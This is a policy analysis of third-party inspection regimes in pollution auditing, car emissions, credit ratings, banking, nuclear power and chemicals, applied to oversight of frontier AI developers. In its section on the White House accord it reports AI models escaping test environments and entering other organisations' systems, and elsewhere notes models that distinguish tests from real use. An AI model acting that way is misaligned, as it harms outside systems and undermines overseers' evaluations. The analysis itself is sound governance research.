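In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Among other safeguards, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. Some auditors presumably reported pollution levels they had never measured.

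Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
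- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

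In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system didn't work by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The difference can't be due to the number of auditors either, because both groups of plants drew on many of the same firms and each plant had one auditor at a time.

The trial's main weakness is that it introduced all the parts of the new system together, so the randomised comparison can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the rechecks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution, an assigned auditor might still make up the readings. Evidence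 from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself.

Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around a new system. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial didn't test whether plants would agree to fund one. Truthful reports reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them, sometimes by ordering a plant's electricity cut off.

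### Smog checks in New York State

Car owners in New York State can take a required emissions test at any licensed station, and most stations also repair cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A loyal customer may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs, and an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back to the same station the next year.

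On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival therefore turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals. Stations with more rivals were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

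Several comparisons suggest that the higher pass rates came from cheating for customers who might leave:

- **Fleet stations.** Some 442 stations tested only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a police department or a university. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby.
- **Older cars.** A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets indicators that take time to recover. The test allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for the older cars, which were easier to cheat for, but had almost no effect on the newer ones.
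- **New stations.** Stations in their first year had few loyal customers, and their pass rates rose about four times as fast with each extra rival as those of established stations.
- **Luxury cars.** Their owners were less likely to switch stations, and extra rivals had no clear effect on their pass rates.

The comparison with fleet stations comes closest to separating the number of inspectors from the customer's power to choose, because fleet stations don't lose customers to nearby stations, however many there are. With no other station nearby, fleet stations also passed about 4 percentage points fewer vehicles than public stations, after the same adjustments. This gap is nearly 50 times the effect of one extra rival. It may partly reflect heavier use of police cars and utility vans than of family cars, but it is at least consistent with public stations being lenient even when they have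 no close rival.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition within 0.2 miles led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of the roughly two million failures in the same period. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was anywhere near as common with the newer test, the number of close rivals explains only a small part of the cheating. However, drivers will travel more than 0.2 miles for an easy test, so a station with no rival that close still had competition.

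Inspectors who wrongly pass even a few cars can do a lot of harm, because the worst 1% of cars produce about a fifth of all emissions. The same would be true of AI if a few models posed most of the danger.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't be certain of cause and effect, because stations chose where to open. Mechanics at neighbouring stations might also teach each other how to cheat, although that wouldn't easily explain why luxury cars were an exception.

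Fixing the price in New York may have made the cheating worse, because inspectors could not compete honestly by charging less. The Gujarat trial also fixed the auditor's fee, but plants could not choose their auditor, so auditors had no customers to win by being lenient. If a government set a standard fee for AI evaluations but let developers choose the evaluator, evaluators would have the same incentive to be lenient as New York's inspectors.

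### When a credit-rating agency gains a rival

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the American market for credit ratings, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Regulators hoped that more competition would improve the market. Fitch, a much smaller agency, then grew through mergers. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

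Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so the competition Moody's and S&P faced varied. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the ratings they gave under more and less competition from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. After adjusting for each firm's finances and lasting characteristics, the figure was about one firm in nine. The effect was larger for firms with heavy debts, which have more to gain from a good rating.

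The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, firms that S&P rated as risky ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe ("investment grade"). The ratio was only 2.2 where Fitch had 31%. A ratio of 1 would mean the ratings had no predictive value. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on fewer than 200 defaults, but the ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

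Ratings shopping can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead reduced the future profits agencies could expect from a good reputation, so agencies had less reason to risk annoying a client.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that also differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where demand for credit was higher or where defaults were harder to predict from company accounts. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. They also excluded regulated firms from some tests, according to the research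 review in Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*. Fitch had a large share of ratings in regulated industries such as utilities and finance, so those industries could have produced some of the pattern Becker and Milbourn found. It is therefore unsettled whether Fitch's growth inflated American corporate ratings.

A later study of Canadian companies by Bae and different colleagues found results closer to Becker and Milbourn's. As S&P expanded in Canada, the smaller agency DBRS gave companies more favourable and less informative ratings.

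#### Insurers and governments

Competition seems to have improved the quality of insurers' ratings. Becker and Milbourn report that Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found these ratings became more informative after S&P entered the market, where A.M. Best was the incumbent agency. That finding is only as reliable as its model of what each insurer's rating should have been.

When credit rating agencies faced a growing competitor, their ratings of governments became more generous in one case and stricter in another. Vu and colleagues studied four agencies' ratings of 132 countries from 2000 to 2016. After Fitch gained market share in a region, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share was associated with ratings 1.6 steps higher at Moody's and 1 step higher at S&P. The effect was stronger when the government paid for its rating. But after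 DBRS gained market share, its three larger rivals became stricter, even though DBRS was slightly more generous than they were.

Vu and colleagues suggest that Moody's and S&P saw Fitch as a serious competitor for clients and matched its generous ratings. With DBRS, they may have preferred to protect their own reputations and make the newcomer look unreliable. This explanation is plausible, but the data cover only the ratings, not the agencies' reasons for them. DBRS's small market share may also have been growing at a time when agencies had other reasons to be strict. The link between competition and generous ratings weakened after Europe and the United States tightened regulation of the agencies from 2010.

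#### What separates the cases

One difference is that S&P, in Vu and colleagues' reading of the insurance study, had to invest in quality to gain market share. Being strict can win business if the people who rely on the results reward it, as with the verifiers in Ball's plan. The number of agencies at the start may also matter. Insurance went from one agency to two, so buyers could compare ratings for the first time, while the corporate market already had two large agencies when Fitch grew.

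Another difference is how much power the issuer has over the agency. Agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but they need the issuer's help to rate complex securities, such as bundles of mortgages, so an issuer can block an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Researchers have repeatedly found inflated ratings for these securities. The studies that Vu and colleagues review found that Moody's and S&P loosened their standards for such securities when they competed with Fitch, and that all three did so when they competed with DBRS. AI verifiers are in a similar position because they also depend on the developer for access.

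Who pays also seems to matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Becker and Milbourn note that competition has had good effects among stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors. But analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right. Many bonds don't come due for 10 or 20 years, so a lenient rating agency can profit for much longer before anyone can prove it wrong.

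Keeping rivals out doesn't reliably prevent inflated credit ratings. Vu and colleagues cite evidence that ratings became inflated after a change in government rules made it harder for new agencies to enter the market. An agency with few rivals can still want to please the borrowers that pay it.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Public supervisors don't usually compete for clients as openly as rating agencies do, but American banks have some choice among them. A bank can operate under a national charter, with a federal supervisor, or under a state charter. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

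Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors from 1996 to 2010. A legal schedule decided whose turn it was, whatever the bank's condition. When banks can choose their supervisor, such a comparison is normally misleading, because banks that prefer a lenient one often differ from those that don't. Both supervisors also applied the same rules and rated banks on the same five-point scale.

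Federal supervisors were almost twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. State supervisors then undid some of these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital to absorb losses.

The arrangement could in theory be efficient if one supervisor did a quick check and the other then did a thorough one. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this because a quick check shouldn't reverse the findings of a thorough one. The gap between the supervisors also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most needed a careful examination.

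Leniency may have contributed to bank failures. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid after the financial crisis. Banks were also more likely to fail later if the gap between their state and federal supervisors was larger. But the schedule randomised only which supervisor examined a bank at a given time, not how lenient each state was, so a weak local economy could have caused both the leniency and the failures. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues stated in the 2013 version of their study that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the published version (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

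The study also leaves out many of the banks that matter most in a crisis. The rotation covered only banks with one of the top two ratings at their last examination, and most of the largest banks were outside it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the effect of strict supervision on local businesses. State supervisors also had fewer staff and less money. The study found no evidence that they were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. So an overseer may be lenient for its own reasons even when a bank can't choose who examines it next.

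#### Taking turns

Before state and federal supervisors began taking turns, both supervised these banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating was much more lenient than having the tougher supervisor examine the banks every time.

A made-up example shows how much detection a regime can lose this way. Suppose a federal examination has a 40% chance of finding a serious problem and a state examination has a 20% chance, and that each examination is independent of the others. Over two years, the chance of finding the problem is:

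| Arrangement | Chance of finding the problem |
|---|---|
| Both supervisors examine the bank every year | 77% |
| The federal supervisor examines it every year | 64% |
| The two supervisors take turns | 52% |

With these numbers, one strict supervisor does better than a strict and a lenient one taking turns, because taking turns replaces some strict examinations with lenient ones. The same would happen if two AI verifiers of unequal quality split a developer's models between them. Taking turns does halve the number of examinations a bank undergoes, which was its purpose.

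#### Switching supervisors before 2008

A bank that dislikes its supervisor can change its charter, merge with another bank or move to another state. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Rosen and by Rezende suggesting that banks have used these routes to find softer supervisors. Their own results also link banks' choice of which state to enter or move to with the leniency of that state's supervisor. State banking departments seem to see banks as customers to attract, since they often advertise their "accessibility" as an advantage of a state charter.

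Banks also switch charters for reasons other than leniency. Small banks may prefer state charters because the supervisory fees are lower, while a national charter can suit a bank that wants branches in many states. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and back. Among the banks in the rotation, switches were fairly uncommon. Before 2008, banks could switch charters to get a more lenient supervisor, and some probably did, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the financial crisis this caused.

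Washington Mutual, the sixth-largest American bank, with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. Both the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC oversaw it. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on inconsistent oversight by the two agencies, which delayed correcting the bank's problems. A second overseer is of limited use if disagreement between the two delays a response.

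### The number of inspectors or the power to choose them

Across these industries, letting those being inspected choose and pay the inspector seems to have done more damage than the number of inspectors. An extra smog station nearby turned about one failure in 80 into a pass, while the Gujarat reforms removed about four in five false reports without reducing the number of auditors. These figures measure different things, and the reforms also included rechecks. Even so, reducing the number of inspectors would be an odd main response to leniency.

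The number of inspectors still matters when clients can choose their inspector, because a client with only one option can't threaten to leave. But the first nearby rival had the largest effect on New York's smog stations. If AI verifiers behave the same way, having two instead of five would prevent only some of the damage from competition, and developers would lose the benefit of different testing methods.

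The effects of choice and payment are hard to separate because the two usually go together. New York's experience suggests that controlling inspection fees isn't enough if the inspector can earn money from the client in other ways. An AI verifier that also sells a developer security advice or testing software, for example, could lose that income by giving a strict evaluation.

The pressure to please clients could be stronger for AI verifiers than for anyone in these studies. The average New York station performed about 600 tests a year, so it would lose little business by offending one car owner. A verifier with three frontier developers as clients might lose a third of its income by offending one. But having so few developers also makes rechecking easier. In Gujarat, engineers repeated one reading in five, while a public authority might be able to repeat the most important tests on every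 frontier model.

Preventing developers from choosing their overseer wouldn't make every overseer strict. State bank supervisors were lenient partly because they lacked staff and money, and because they cared about local jobs. A government AI agency could have the same weaknesses, especially if it thought strict testing would make its country lose the lead in AI.

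## What happened when rival firms policed each other

When public inspectors lack staff or expertise, an industry can try to police itself. Its members know the technology well, and the models of stable coalitions suggest that a few firms can restrain each other more easily than many can. American nuclear operators did this. But a few firms can also agree more easily to get around a rule, as German carmakers did. American chemical companies tried self-regulation with a much larger group.

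### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Public trust in the whole industry collapsed, and utilities eventually abandoned nearly 100 planned or partly built plants. Later that year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. It had 26 members around 2010 and 22 by 2025.

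The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its evaluators visit each plant about every two years. They include staff from other utilities, which expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The evaluators watch operators handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules, and grade it from 1 to 5. They then brief the utility's chief executive. If a company doesn't fix its problems, INPO can raise them with its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

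These methods took time to develop. In INPO's first five years, some operators ignored its findings. INPO then began grading the plants, and it now discusses the grades with all the chief executives at an annual conference, where a low grade is embarrassing.

INPO gives its evaluations to the operators' collective insurer, and the grades affect what each operator pays for insurance. According to the blogger Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The need for insurance seems to have kept every operator in INPO, like the penalty on outsiders in the game with five developers.

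INPO is also backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them itself and can shut them down. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator hasn't reported it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

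Operators accepted all this because an accident at any plant could hurt all of them. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, also made them share the cost of a large accident, so they in effect insured each other, as Devanney points out. The title of the main academic study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. They also lost little by helping each other, since most utilities sold electricity in their own territory and couldn't take each other's customers. INPO says the cooperation has continued even though some utilities now compete.

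Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% in the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time measures reliability more directly than safety, though a plant that often shuts down unexpectedly is unlikely to be safe. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused, because operators were gaining experience and facing a stricter regulator over the same period. Since they all joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with.

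Two layers of inspection also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster, and later reviews found that neither the plant nor the NRC had followed established procedures.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. A review commissioned by the utilities in 1985 recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused. The public therefore has to trust that the insurer and the NRC will act on what INPO finds.

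### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry also had a shared reputation to repair. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public didn't distinguish between companies.

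In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required its members (about 180 when King and Lenox studied them) to adopt it. The programme included more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but it didn't set results that companies had to achieve. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

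Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox studied whether such a programme could work without penalties. Members might still improve because they feared embarrassment, came to share higher standards or learned better methods from each other. But they might instead enjoy the improved reputation without doing the work. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the study sampled 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and product type. It found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. King and Lenox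 concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The programme may even have protected careless companies. Before it existed, outsiders could learn something about a company from how it responded to public pressure. Once careful and careless companies had signed the same code, they looked more alike. Membership was therefore most valuable to companies with something to hide, and King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen".

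Each member of a group of 180 can hide among the others. But Responsible Care is better evidence about missing checks than about the number of firms, because it differed from INPO in both. Large groups can also hire outside auditors, and the trade journalist Basta reported that Responsible Care later made compliance and auditing mandatory. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later summarised the research as showing that effective programmes are backed by a threat from outside the industry, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

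An industry's size probably still affects how practical firms' checks on each other are. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for oil drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission warned that differences between the industries would complicate this, since American reactors were on only 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities.

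### German carmakers and their small tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. A car can neutralise most of them by spraying a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly takes more fluid, so the car needs either a bigger tank, which uses up boot space, or more frequent refills, which annoy drivers.

The European Commission (2021), which enforces the EU's competition law, found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded until October 2014 to avoid competing on cleaner exhaust, although they had the technology to do better than the law required. After years of technical meetings, the companies agreed in June 2009 to use small tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid that would last 10,000 kilometres, which they thought meant 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373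 million. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing because it was the first to reveal the cartel. DieselNet reported that this was the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development.

At least one member may not have kept to the agreement. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that BMW always built tanks well above the agreed size and that the Commission recognised this, though BMW had an obvious interest in saying so.

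The Commission described an agreement not to do more than the law required, but *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the cars didn't even meet the legal limit on the road. In road tests, diesel cars with AdBlue systems emitted about three times the limit on average, and nearly three quarters of the models exceeded it. The average AdBlue tank held 16 liters, about 13 too few to comply. The Commission had no authority to rule on whether cars met emission limits; that was up to national governments. The study found no evidence that the three companies explicitly agreed to break the limit or to use software that cheats in emissions tests, but an internal report from 2011 had warned that the new limit would require much more AdBlue.

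#### Why three could risk what one could not

Each company could have fitted small tanks on its own to save money. Alé-Chilet and colleagues explain that the companies agreed to do it together because this lowered the penalties they could expect. When several companies break a rule together, each takes less of the blame, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole industry. None of them wants to report the others. A regulator looking for unusually small tanks also won't find any, because the other cars have small tanks too.

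In a made-up example, a company gains €120 million if it is the only one to fit small tanks, partly by taking customers from rivals with less boot space. It has a 30% chance of being caught and fined €500 million, so its expected fine is €150 million and it is better off complying. If three companies fit small tanks together, each gains only €100 million because none has an advantage over the other two. But if the chance of being caught also falls to 20% and the fine to €400 million, each company's expected fine is only €80 million, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

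Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have done otherwise. Car buyers and manufacturers gained, but the extra pollution left society worse off by €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion. The companies paid fines equal to a little over half of the €1.57 billion.

The three companies earned about half the revenue in the European car market, which had 21 other manufacturers. In one version of the study's estimates, the whole industry would have complied if the three had not colluded. In another, the industry would have fallen short anyway, and the cartel only made its members' cars dirtier. A few leading firms may therefore have led the others to miss the legal standard, but this depends on assumptions about tanks that were never built.

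Better measurement seems to have helped. For years, regulators had tested cars only in the laboratory. After the EU changed its test to reflect real driving more closely, the three companies used more fluid and their cars' emissions fell. But the new test came after a separate scandal over Volkswagen's cheating software, which also gave the companies reason to behave better.

### How closely frontier AI resembles these industries

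| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | German carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26, later 22 | About 180 | 3 out of 24 in the market |
| Shared fate | One accident could hurt all of them, and they shared the bill | A shared reputation, but no shared bill | Breaking the limit together made each one safer from punishment |
| Outside enforcement | A regulator that could close plants, and an insurer | None for the code itself | National governments with a reason to be lenient, and later the EU's competition authority |
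| Visibility of breaches | Regular inspections by peers and the regulator | Companies assessed themselves | Laboratory tests missed pollution on the road |

The number of firms alone doesn't explain these results. The most successful group was neither the smallest nor the largest, and the smallest group worked against the rule. Firms in a small group can more easily cooperate, whether to prevent breaches or to hide them, so it matters a great deal which of the two benefits them more.

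*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, but also that developers are racing for market share. Unlike a power station, an AI developer could win customers from a rival that had an accident. When the US Commerce Department had Anthropic suspend Fable 5, rivals had a chance to attract Anthropic's customers. Developers therefore have more reason to help each other prevent a catastrophe than to help a rival avoid a smaller failure.

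Shared insurance could strengthen the common interest. The article, written by an employee of an AI insurance company, presents joint ownership of a compulsory insurer by the major developers as the ideal. If five developers split a $10 billion claim equally, an accident at one would cost each of the others $2 billion, so they would have good reason to want one another inspected. With 180 members, each share would be only about $56 million. But in the five-member case, the developer that caused the accident would also pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so the insurer would have to charge careless members more, as nuclear operators' insurer does.

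INPO's practice of using visiting engineers would be harder to copy. A utility can show another utility how it maintains a pump without losing anything, but an AI developer's methods are a large part of what it sells. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals, so it is unlikely to invite their engineers in. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan or liaison from elsewhere, but an AI version would probably need permanent inspectors who don't return to a rival company.

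Peer oversight among AI developers would also need the backing of a regulator like the NRC. American developers don't need an operating licence that a regulator can withdraw, so they have less to fear from a poor private evaluation than a nuclear operator does. Developers that write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance are more like the early members of Responsible Care.

Of these cases, the carmakers' is the most like frontier AI in how hard breaches are to detect. Regulators could measure a tank but couldn't easily tell whether it was big enough. Similarly, an overseer can confirm that an AI model has safeguards without knowing whether they will hold. Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from real use, though their developers may not have intended this.

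Comparing developers with each other wouldn't solve the problem if they coordinated. For example, they could lower FAR.AI's peer-based minimum standard by all agreeing to spend less on defence. An overseer would also need a standard based on the danger itself, such as a limit on how much help a model may give someone planning a biological attack.

Rewarding the first company to confess, as the EU did with Daimler, might make such agreements riskier. But Daimler and Volkswagen came forward only after investigators had searched their offices, when documents from the Volkswagen scandal were likely to expose the cartel anyway. A group of three has few potential informers, and each may have more to lose by talking than by staying silent.

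## Joint safety commitments by AI developers

Since 2024, governments have persuaded groups of developers to make the same safety promises together. The three main examples are the commitments made at a summit in Seoul, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the White House accord.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
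| Members | 16 companies at first, others later | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others; xAI in part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia |
| Notable absentees | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Meta, Chinese developers | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers |
| Main promise | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Give the EU a framework that meets set criteria | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
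| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The EU's AI Office | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| Cost of a breach | Embarrassment | Fines under the AI Act | Embarrassment |

### From Seoul to the White House

In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks that set limits on the risks they would accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those limits. But each company chose its own limits, much as members of Responsible Care chose their own targets for reducing waste.

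*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 signatories had published a framework and six had not. The six were Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The list of signatories therefore made the regime's coverage look much wider than it was.

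The EU's code is backed by the AI Act, which applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Signing the code is one way for them to show that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the summer of 2025, most of the leading Western developers signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Mistral, which had not published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

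#### The accord's four layers

The White House accord has far fewer members than the other two. Its signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, as described by the Indian news agency IANS:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
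- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The promise about hacking followed several accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models got out of their test environments.

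Hindustan Times reported that several guests at the White House meeting didn't sign the accord, including Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and leaders of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had both published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, so they weren't avoiding safety commitments altogether.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, although its text leaves open turning the measures into law. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but according to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, nobody knew who would sit on it or whether companies would have to follow its decisions.

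The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practices. These meetings could spread better safeguards, but the German carmakers reached their agreement on small tanks through regular technical meetings. An outside overseer at the meetings would make a similar agreement harder to reach.

#### Why the accord leaves out speed

The accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, and Gan expects it will not slow the race. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent company had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

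Trump and Huang, two of the accord's most prominent signatories, might not have signed it if it had included a speed limit. That would be an example of the tradeoff between coverage and strictness. But the White House may never have considered a limit, since Trump presented AI as a contest in which there would be "a winner and a loser".

#### Did stricter terms put companies off?

Meta's choices suggest that penalties for a breach can affect which developers sign. It joined both voluntary regimes but refused to sign the EU code, which is connected to fines. xAI also signed the accord but only part of the EU code.

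The code still attracted more of the leading Western developers than a simple tradeoff would predict. This is probably because the AI Act applied to them anyway, so they had less to gain by refusing. The Act works a little like the penalty on outsiders in the game with five developers. A government that can impose obligations on every developer doesn't have to weaken those obligations until the most reluctant developer agrees.

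Three regimes are too few to establish this, and they differ in much more than size and strictness. Companies also chose whether to sign the accord. A developer that already planned to hire an auditor gave up little by signing, so if signatories turn out to be safer than other companies, the accord may not be the reason. The regimes have also had little time to produce results. By early December 2026, the accord was two months old, and the AI Office had been able to impose fines for only four months.

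### What the developers' frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

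Anthropic's framework scored highest overall (34%), followed by those of OpenAI (33%), the Abu Dhabi company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The Canadian developer Cohere's scored lowest. The table's last column combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
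| Analysing risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A company that copied the best promise on every criterion would score three times the median. Finding this required a comparison between developers, which supports the case for having several of them. But adding more companies' frameworks can raise the combined score and never lower it, and some of the promises may be easy to make. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company can more easily promise strict safeguards for dangerous models if it doesn't expect to build one soon.

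The weakest areas were fairly basic:

- Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already thought of, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- None scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check.
- The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.
- All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

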